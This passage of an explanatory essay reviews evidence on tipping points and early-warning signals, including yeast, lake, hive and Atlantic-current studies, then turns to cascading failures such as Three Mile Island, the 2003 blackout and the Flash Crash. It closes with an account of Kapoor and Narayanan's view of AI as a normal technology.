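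It doesn't follow that slower is always safer:

- *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) describes a model that fails only at middling speeds and survives both slower and faster changes.
- Ritchie and colleagues note that a system can survive a brief trip past a dangerous threshold if conditions return quickly enough. But in some models, reversing the conditions too fast causes the very collapse that the reversal was supposed to prevent.
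- *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) reports that slowing a change may not be enough, because some of the networks it models are safe only if the change nearly stops.
- Slyman and Jones found that random noise can tip their system well below the critical speed, and makes tipping much more likely than noise or speed would alone.

These models therefore don't prove that every delay to a technology reduces the danger. Someone arguing for a delay would need to know roughly how fast the society can adapt.

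### What the equations leave open

The models show that calm can precede collapse, but not that any particular society is near a threshold or even has one. The fishery equation has a threshold because it was written with one, so using it to argue that a society will collapse assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

Changing one sign is enough to remove the jump from the equation used to explain hysteresis:

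dx/dt = −3x − x³ + λ

The original term, 3x, is a positive feedback because it pushes x further from zero. The new term, −3x, is a negative feedback because it pushes x back toward zero. With −3x, the equation has exactly one steady state for every λ. As λ goes from −2 to 2, x moves smoothly from about −0.6 to 0.6, and if λ returns to its old value, so does x. Markets often contain negative feedback. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and mining companies dig for more.

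Most large systems have both kinds of feedback, and it can be very hard to tell which will be stronger. Lohmann's main example is the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. The current also brings salt, which makes the northern water heavy enough to sink, and this sinking keeps the current going. A weaker current would bring less salt, which could weaken it further. But it would also bring less heat to Greenland, so the ice there would melt more slowly and release less of the fresh water that disrupts the current.

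Part of a large system can also fail without the rest. In simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, either the northern or the southern part can collapse while the other survives. This possibility favours the argument from mechanisms, which depends on small failures coming before large ones. A government that loses the ice or the power grid in one region may learn enough to save the rest.

Anyone who wants to apply these models to a real case has to measure several things:

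- the state of the system (X) and the pressure on it (μ), in units that somebody records regularly;
- the feedbacks, to find out whether a small departure grows or shrinks, and whether a second stable state exists;
- how fast the system recovers from small disturbances, and whether its recovery is slowing;
- how large the random shocks are compared with the distance to the edge;
- how fast the pressure is changing compared with the recovery.

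Even this may not be enough for a forecast. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) add that the forecaster needs grounds for extending the trend to the threshold, and that a very good fit to past data, even over a long period, doesn't guarantee this.

A bank comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. Its managers know how much depositors withdraw each day and how large its losses are. They also understand the positive feedback, in which people who hear that others are withdrawing their savings may hurry to do the same. But researchers haven't even agreed on what X should be for a whole society's response to a new technology. Employment, trust in government and deaths from accidents are all reasonable choices, and one could be close to a threshold while the others are far from any.

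## Experiments and field data on tipping points

In a flask of yeast, biologists can measure nearly everything these models require. They can also increase the stress on the population as slowly as they like, wipe it out and start again with another. Yeast is therefore a good first test of whether a system's past reveals an approaching threshold.

Researchers usually look for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. They can measure recovery directly by disturbing the system and timing its return. This isn't possible with systems such as oceans, so they more often study natural fluctuations.

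### Measuring a slow recovery

Suppose x is the distance between a population and its usual level, and someone measures it every day. In the simplest description,

x tomorrow = ρ × (x today) + a random shock

Here ρ is the *autocorrelation*, the share of a departure from the usual level that remains at the next measurement. It equals e^(−αδ), where α is the recovery speed and δ is the time between measurements, so ρ approaches 1 as α approaches zero. Slow recovery also lets the effects of shocks accumulate, which raises the *variance*, the average squared distance from the usual level. If a typical shock has size s, the variance is s²/(1 − ρ²).

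| Autocorrelation ρ | Days until half of a disturbance has faded | Variance, in units of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Variance also rises if the shocks get bigger, as they might for a fishery in a stormy decade, so researchers prefer to see both numbers rise together. They usually calculate each over a moving window of recent data and test whether it trends upward.

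Detecting a rise in ρ, the correlation between successive measurements, takes a lot of data. When ρ goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the recovery speed has roughly halved, a serious change. But with 50 measurements before the change and 50 after it, the typical error in the estimated difference is also about 0.1. A researcher would need more than 200 measurements from each period to be reasonably sure that ρ had risen.

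### Yeast and salt

Yeast cells digest table sugar outside their walls and feed partly on what their neighbours have broken down, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, used this effect to build a system with a known threshold. Every day they moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar water and discarded the rest, which has the same effect as a high death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they kept one part in 750.

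They first located the threshold by starting populations at many different densities. At a factor of 250, the yeast always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, dense populations settled at a steady level and sparse ones died out. At higher factors, every population died. The stable state and the threshold had met and disappeared, as in the fishery equation.

Dai and colleagues then let at least 46 populations settle at each dilution factor and followed them for five days. Nearer the threshold, fluctuations relative to the average density grew more than fourfold. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. The populations also became more fragile, and one day in salty water killed those at the higher dilution factors, while those at the lower ones recovered.

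This is very good evidence that critical slowing down occurs in living things and can appear well before a collapse, but weaker evidence that anyone could use it to forecast one. Each population stayed at a single dilution factor, and the researchers calculated the variance across dozens of copies. A fishery manager has only one fishery and must get the same statistics from its history. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, a paper on another yeast experiment, reports that measurements get noisier close to the threshold, so researchers need to watch for longer when there is less time left.

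### Bass in a lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried the method on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, and it had only 39 adult largemouth bass to eat them. In 2008 and 2009 the researchers added 42 more. The bass bred, the small fish hid or were eaten, and the amounts of animal plankton and algae began to rise and fall. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one already full of bass. The researchers left that second lake alone so they could tell whether changes in the first came from the added bass or from something else, such as the weather.

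Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. By the summer of 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, its variance was much higher than in the neighbouring lake and its recovery speed was close to zero. Skewness, or how lopsided the fluctuations are, also reached high values. It showed no systematic change in the yeast, so that sign, at least, isn't universal.

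Carpenter and colleagues say they had created "ideal conditions" for detecting warnings. They changed the lake slowly, measured it constantly and knew what change to expect. They also changed only one lake, and the warnings came when its food web was already reorganising. The experiment didn't test whether someone who saw the warnings could still have stopped the change.

### A quarter of the group

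*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest thing to such an experiment on people. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

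The five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent kept the old name. On average, only 6 percent of their ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the ordinary members switched. If the size of the minority made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that the five groups that switched were the five with the largest minorities. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

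An observer who counted only the names in use would have learned little from the failures. A group with 21 percent confederates looked stable, although in a group of 24 people that is one person short of the number that overturned the convention in other groups. The observer needed to know how many people were committed to the new name, but a count of names in use does not distinguish them from people who had only tried it.

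The experiment shows that a social threshold can exist, but its size probably doesn't carry over to other settings. People care little what a stranger's face is called, but they defend their religion or language even when they suffer for it. The members also met at random, while real people mostly deal with the same friends and colleagues, and the confederates never gave up. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not universal. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, a 2024 review, gives estimates from other research ranging from 3.5 to 40 percent. With a range that wide, a campaigner who has won over a tenth of a population can't tell whether success is close.

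### Collapses that came by chance

The yeast and lake researchers knew which populations they were pushing towards a threshold, whereas people who look for warning signs in history usually start from known collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this can be badly misleading.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated many populations in which births and deaths happened at random. As with the yeast, a population that fell below a certain density would die out, but the conditions never changed, so they weren't driving any population towards a threshold. Over a long enough time, 266 populations collapsed by chance. Just before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation had risen much more in many of the 266 than in identical populations that survived.

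This happens because a population in this simulation always tends to return to its usual level, so it can reach the edge only through a rapid run of bad luck. During such a run, each measurement is close to the one before and far from the usual level, which raises both indicators. When the warning appeared, a population was still more likely to recover than to die out, so the fact that these populations later collapsed doesn't show that the warnings were correct.

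Boettiger and Hastings compare the mistake to a criminal case, *People v. Collins*, that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968. A mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the offender's description, and the lower court convicted a man who matched it. But among 12 million innocent people we would expect about one match, so a match alone is far from proof. The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to confuse the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

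Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fisheries are approaching a threshold, and that warning signs appear in 8 of these and in 198 (20 percent) of the other 990. Someone who studies only the 10 that collapse will report that the signs came first in 80 percent of cases. But when a manager sees the signs in her own fishery, the chance that it is near a threshold is only about 4 percent (8 of 206).

Climate researchers have often tested their methods on ancient shifts they already knew about. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, a 2010 paper, describes an "excellent prediction" of the end of a much warmer climate about 34 million years ago. To judge that result, we would also need to run the same method on long periods when the climate didn't shift and count the false alarms.

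Histories of financial crashes have the same defect when they list the warnings that people ignored, because hardly anyone writes about the years when the same warnings came and no crash followed. A collection of false alarms has the opposite defect, because it leaves out the warnings that proved right. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments avoid the problem, because the researchers see every population, including those that survive. More specific methods can also help. When Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of an approaching threshold to each of the 266 collapses, the results correctly showed no approaching threshold in any of them, though they warn that the fallacy can still affect such models.

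### Dating the end of an ocean current

The best-known dispute over warning signs concerns the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to estimate when it would collapse. Direct measurements of the current cover only about twenty years, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. The variance and autocorrelation of these temperatures had both risen. Extending the trend to the point where recovery would stop put the collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095, if emissions continued as expected.

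Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, which raises three problems with any such date. The forecast assumes a particular kind of threshold and a steady approach to it. Temperatures in one patch of sea may not represent the whole current. Ships in the nineteenth century also took far fewer measurements than satellites and buoys do now, so a change in how people filled the gaps can look like a change in the ocean. When they allowed for these uncertainties, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

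The 95 percent range in the 2023 forecast was therefore much too narrow. It covered only the error that would remain if the method's assumptions were right, but most of the uncertainty is about those assumptions.

Researchers still disagree. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that the current is nearing a tipping point, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) denies that it has weakened so far. In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss the evidence. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report broad agreement that global warming will weaken the current, but also that statistical warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The specialists were particularly worried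 about false positives. Their report has not been peer reviewed, but it is a useful guide to their views.

Climate models differ on whether the AMOC has a threshold at all. In a Danish Meteorological Institute study described in UA.News' *Model found no point of no return for AMOC collapse*, simulated warming of about 7°C cut the flow from around 17 million to 6 million cubic metres a second. The flow began to recover as soon as the warming reversed, though full recovery could take centuries. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), a Utrecht University release published by SciTechDaily, reports that the AMOC's survival may depend on the speed of warming. If so, there might be no fixed temperature at which it fails, and critical slowing down need not precede its collapse.

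### No earlier cases to check

Lohmann thinks the lack of past cases is a more basic problem than poor data. Forecasters can test a new method for predicting earthquakes or market crashes on earlier ones. Nobody has seen human emissions shut down an ocean current, so forecasters have to get the first case right. Lohmann calls this a "zero-shot" prediction problem and concludes that such a forecast needs a very strong theory before anyone relies on it.

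He also explains why the theory isn't strong enough yet. Slowing recovery shows that the present state is becoming less stable, but it doesn't show what comes next, and the Atlantic may have several possible states, including ones where only part of the current stops. The present state may also have a threshold on each side, one in the past and one in the future. The current would recover slowly near either, so slow recovery alone would not show which one was close. Finally, emissions are changing conditions quickly compared with how fast the deep ocean responds, while the standard method assumes that the ocean keeps up.

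The current has probably changed abruptly before, during the last ice age, but conditions were very different then, and the 2026 workshop found the evidence for a total collapse in those periods less robust than scientists once thought. It is also worth testing the method on simulated oceans, though this only shows whether it works for oceans that behave like the simulation.

The argument applies to any change without a precedent, including the effect of a new transformative technology on a society. If nobody can check a method, its predictions of safety are as untested as its predictions of danger.

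### Ten beehives

Beehives collapse often enough for researchers to compare those that fail with those that survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were heavily infested with mites and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes, because bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer.

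Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also often rose in the hives that survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how well its trend separated the two groups. The score is the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen hive that collapsed as more at risk than a randomly chosen hive that survived. A perfect indicator scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

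| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was falling hive temperature, and even that was not very good. When Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm level that best separated the groups and applied it to the 20-minute readings, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives.

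Ten hives are too few to show whether the indicator works. With five in each group, a worthless indicator could easily score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 by chance, and a fairly good one could also score in that range. Temperature is also a poor proxy for colony size, because some colonies shrank for weeks while their hives stayed warm.

The simulations are more persuasive because the researchers could measure the colony itself. With a year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant warning, however often they measured. With a much longer record, warnings became detectable after about 1,600 days, but mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony within one or two years. The colonies may well have been slowing down as the theory says, but nobody could have used that as a warning.

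### When no warning means little

The method has worked best where the pressure rose slowly, the random shocks were small, and researchers took frequent measurements and had something to compare them with. It also works only for some kinds of threshold. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects models in which a sudden collapse comes without the usual signs. In one, the numbers of a prey species vary less as predators push it towards extinction. In another, dry ground spreads from one patch of vegetation to the next, although each patch by itself is still far from its own threshold. Recovery can also slow down in a model that changes smoothly and has no threshold.

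Links between systems can also shorten the warning. Ashwin and colleagues modelled a slow system that drives a faster one. When the slow system tips, it can tip the fast one while it is still collapsing. Someone who watches only the fast system may see nothing unusual until the slow one is already failing.

How reassuring the absence of warning signs is depends on the kind of danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system is approaching a threshold, and that warning signs appear in 60 percent of systems approaching one and 30 percent of those that aren't. If no signs appear, the chance falls only to about 6 percent. If the danger is instead a sudden shock that gives no warning, the absence of signs is equally likely whether or not the shock is coming, so the chance stays at 10 percent.

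Most research on ecological tipping points relies on models, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* cites a large analysis of field data that could rarely detect a threshold. Some thresholds may have gone unnoticed, but many ecosystems may change gradually, without crossing one.

When people can disturb a system on purpose, they can measure how quickly it recovers instead of waiting for natural fluctuations. Dai and colleagues learned a great deal by exposing yeast to salt for one day. A hospital can switch off its computer records for an hour and measure how long the wards take to return to normal. If recovery from the same drill takes longer every year, the hospital is becoming more fragile, whether or not it has a threshold.

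## Cascading failures in tightly coupled systems

A hospital that switches off its records system for an hour learns how it copes with that one fault, but much less about how it would cope if the records failed during a power cut while the spare generator was away for repair. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems the worst accidents come from combinations of failures like this, and that no amount of care can prevent them all.

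### Perrow's theory

Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and valves that a maintenance crew had left closed blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Each of these faults was fairly ordinary, and the plant could probably have withstood any one of them alone.

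Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. One was interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The other was tight coupling, which gave the operators too little time to work out what was happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common.

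He sorted many kinds of organisation by these two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, mines, research firms |

Perrow thought nobody could perfectly manage a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. Because the system is complex, people on the spot must be free to improvise, since only they can see what has gone wrong. But because it is tightly coupled, everyone must also carry out planned responses immediately, without stopping to discuss them. He argued that an organisation can't do both.

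Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers added metal plates late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, so some of the fuel melted. Safeguards can also lead people to take more risks, as when ships with radar go faster in fog.

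Backups also help less than they seem to if one cause can disable them all. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. But if a flood or a careless repair disables both once in 10,000 uses, a joint failure is about a hundred times more likely. A third pump in the same basement would hardly reduce the risk.

### The reply from reliable organisations

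Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, with very few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*.

On an aircraft carrier, sailors follow a strict chain of command during routine work. When many planes are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. The crew trains constantly, and officers reward people who report their own mistakes. If this description is right, an organisation can combine central control with improvisation after all. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't show how often others with the same habits fail. A navy can also spend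 far more on training than most companies.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. That history looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan reasoned that if the Berkeley researchers were right, the archives should contain few serious near misses and good evidence of learning.

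He found many near misses, and safeguards had contributed to some of them. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway.

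Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. The near misses alone don't settle the question, just as Petrov's false alarm doesn't, but Sagan's evidence about learning does more to weaken the optimists' case. He found that commanders sometimes concealed errors, or blamed an individual without fixing the underlying cause, so the organisation learned less from its failures than it could have.

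Critics often object that almost nothing could refute Perrow's theory. A serious accident in a complex, tightly coupled system confirms it, while a long run without one may only mean that one hasn't happened yet. Perrow gave no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can classify a system after learning whether it had an accident. He also excluded some famous disasters, such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, because he blamed them on bad management, which makes it harder to say what would count against the theory.

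Perrow's theory is easier to test as a claim about relative risk. In 2001 Frederick Wolf reported that more complex oil refineries in the United States had more accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. This finding supports Perrow's view that complexity adds risk, but not his stronger claim that a catastrophe is inevitable. A risk that exists in principle may also be too small to worry about.

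### Two networks that need each other

Physicists have studied a simpler kind of coupling that they can measure exactly. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; revised version in *Nature*, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity.

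Start with one network, in which links join randomly chosen pairs of stations and each station has four links on average. Some stations fail at random, and a share p remains. A station works only if it still belongs to the one large connected cluster. If P is the share of all stations that work, the chance that a station has no link to that cluster is e^(−4P), so

P = p × (1 − e^(−4P)).

Now pair each station with a computer in a second network of the same kind. A station works only if its computer does, and the reverse. Both have to belong to the large cluster in their own network, so the condition applies twice:

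P = p × (1 − e^(−4P))²

Solving the two equations gives very different results:

| Share left after the first failures | Still working, single network | Still working, linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | none |
| 30% | 9% | none |
| 25% | none | none |

The single network shrinks gradually as p falls and disappears at p = 1/4. The linked pair collapses at p = 2.4554/4, or about 0.61. Just above that threshold, 31 percent of each network still works, and just below it nothing does. This is another bifurcation, in which a working state ceases to exist. An engineer who had tested only single networks would expect the system to survive losing almost 75 percent of its stations, but it fails after losing 39 percent.

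The collapse happens in rounds. Failed stations disable their computers. This cuts other computers off from their cluster, which disables more stations. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations with 128,000 stations in which the damage grows very slowly for many rounds and then suddenly destroys everything. In a finite network, chance also matters near the threshold, so the same share of initial failures may destroy one network but not another.

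A single network with a few highly connected hubs survives random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, interdependent networks with hubs are more fragile than those without.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The networks are very large and random, every station depends on exactly one randomly chosen computer, anything outside the main cluster stops at once, and nobody repairs anything. Havlin and colleagues report that the collapse is still abrupt when 80 percent of stations and computers depend on a partner, but gradual again when only 10 percent do. Real control computers often have batteries, and emergency power for enough of them could therefore prevent a sudden collapse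 rather than only delay it.

The physicists show a simulated cascade on a map of Italy's actual power stations. People often cite the Italian blackout of September 2003 as a real example of such a cascade, but the map doesn't record which stations and computers failed that night.

### The blackout of August 2003

Six weeks before the Italian blackout, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the sequence, which began in the Ohio territory of a company called FirstEnergy:

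- **13:31.** A generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, so the Cleveland area had to import more power.
- **14:14.** The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Nothing warned the operators, who took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well.
- **14:41.** The main server running the alarms failed. A backup took over the stalled program and failed too, 13 minutes later.
- **15:05 to 15:41.** Three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.
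- **15:39 to 16:05.** Smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland began to fail under the extra load.
- **16:05:57.** Another major line, Sammis–Star, shut down, and the failure began to spread beyond Ohio.
- **16:13.** The cascade was essentially over. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped.

The regional coordinator should have noticed the danger, but its monitoring was also impaired. An analyst had turned off the monitoring program's automatic schedule to fix a fault and forgotten to turn it back on before going to lunch.

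Safeguards helped the failure to spread. Protective relays disconnect a line when they detect the low voltage and high current of a short circuit. During the cascade, overloaded lines had similar voltages and currents, so the relays disconnected them even though they had no short circuit. The disconnections protected the equipment, which is partly why engineers could restore most of the power within days, but each one overloaded other lines.

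The Task Force estimated that by about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and that even this might have been too late. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. It stopped spreading partly because the disturbance weakened with distance, and partly because denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb it.

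The record beforehand looked reassuring to anyone watching individual lines. FirstEnergy knew of no lasting failure caused by trees on the three lines since the start of 2001. Operators had managed higher demand earlier in the summer. Simulations show that even at 15:05 that afternoon, just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults. It could not have survived several in a row without adjustments in between.

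Other parts of the record were alarming. In 1994, operators cut off customers in Cleveland to prevent a voltage collapse. In May 2003, American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, showed FirstEnergy a study in which nine pairs of faults would each probably black out north-east Ohio. Trees had helped cause large western blackouts in 1996, and investigators had already recommended better tree trimming, training and displays. The industry's reliability council had no effective way to check whether companies followed such recommendations.

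The past did contain the relevant lesson, in near misses and other companies' accidents. Events in July 1996 show that people could learn it. A power line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until two million people had lost power. Similar faults occurred the next day, but an operator contained them by quickly cutting off some customers by hand.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Stock markets can fail much faster than power grids. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

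Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 14:32 an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

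This rule created a positive feedback loop. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. The E-Mini fell about 3 percent in the four minutes before 14:45.

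At 14:45:28 the exchange's safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise. But many firms had by then stopped trading individual shares because their systems had detected extreme price movements. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By about 15:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, ended the day down 348.

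The five-second pause is good evidence that tight coupling was a large part of the problem, because it added no money or information, only time for people and programs to react. The rest of the official explanation is less certain. The exchange disputed that one seller could have had such a large effect. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 findings had not mentioned, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

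Earlier experience would have suggested that the sale was safe. The same firm had sold a similar number of contracts within the previous year without causing a crash, but it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000. This time it sold that many in about 20 minutes. High trading volume had also seemed to be a sign that a market could absorb large orders, but the regulators' staffs concluded that it isn't a reliable sign in volatile conditions.

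Regulators had warnings before the 2010 crash. In October 1987, programs that sold automatically as prices fell contributed to the worst one-day crash in the history of the Dow. Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk for Wall Street firms, applied Perrow's theory to financial markets in his 2007 book *A Demon of Our Own Design*. These warnings gave regulators a reason to test what automated traders would do if they all withdrew together, although nobody could have used them to predict the date or size of the 2010 crash.

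After the crash, exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too fast. These have probably prevented some absurd trades, but on 24 August 2015 they halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds that held the halted shares, which caused further halts.

### Why airliners are different

Perrow put aircraft in the same category as nuclear plants, yet flying has one of the best safety records of any dangerous activity. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

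The airline safety record supports predictions. Airlines now make about 40 million flights a year. If one flight in 5 million has a fatal accident, we would expect about eight such accidents next year. Allowing for chance, the number would usually fall between 3 and 14. Nobody can make a comparable forecast from 30 technologies or 81 years of nuclear weapons.

The number of flights is one reason, but what happens after a failure matters just as much. An airliner is tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to other airliners. When one crashes, the rest keep flying, and investigators have time to find the cause. Most failures don't cause a crash, because an aircraft can land with one engine. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially, so airlines also learn from flights where nobody was hurt.

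In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. British engineers put a fuselage into a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal split at the corner of an opening. Designers of later jets used the result to make their aircraft stronger. The result stayed useful because airliners change slowly and manufacturers build similar ones for decades.

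When a design changes, its record becomes a worse guide to how it will perform. Boeing's 737 had been flying for half a century when the company added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically. The software was meant to keep the aircraft from climbing too steeply, but it relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The 737's long record was good evidence about its wings and doors, but not about the new software. After the crashes, governments grounded every MAX, which they could do because airlines had other aircraft to fly.

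| | Airliners | North American grid, 2003 | US share trading, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar trials | Tens of millions of flights a year | Many line failures, few huge blackouts | Many trading days, few crashes |
| After one failure | Other aircraft keep flying | Other lines may overload | Other traders may withdraw |
| Investigation | Thorough, and regulators can enforce changes | Thorough, but companies could ignore the advice | Thorough, but missed one trader |
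| Pace of change | Slow | Slow equipment, but heavier use | Very fast |

People can learn well from failures that are frequent enough to count, leave most of the system running, are properly investigated, and happen in a system that changes little afterwards. One system can meet these conditions for some failures and not others. Grid engineers know how often lightning disables a line, because it happens often and rarely spreads. They have seen few blackouts on the scale of 2003, and people were using the grid somewhat differently each time.

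This makes the argument from mechanisms stronger for some technologies than for others. Designers can address the weaker cases by dividing a system so that its parts fail separately. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights although nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The company now releases such updates in stages, so a similar mistake should crash a small number of computers first, leaving time to protect the rest.

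## The dispute over artificial intelligence

A software company that controls how fast an update spreads can stop a faulty one early. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society has similar but looser control over how fast AI spreads. Theirs is probably the strongest argument from mechanisms about AI, because they name the causes that should keep the technology manageable.

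They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from programming. The invention is the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the product is a code editor that uses one. Individuals then make simple apps with the editor, and later, perhaps, everyone has software made for their own needs. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Most of the benefit and harm comes later, when hospitals, employers, courts and customers can still delay a product, change it or refuse it.

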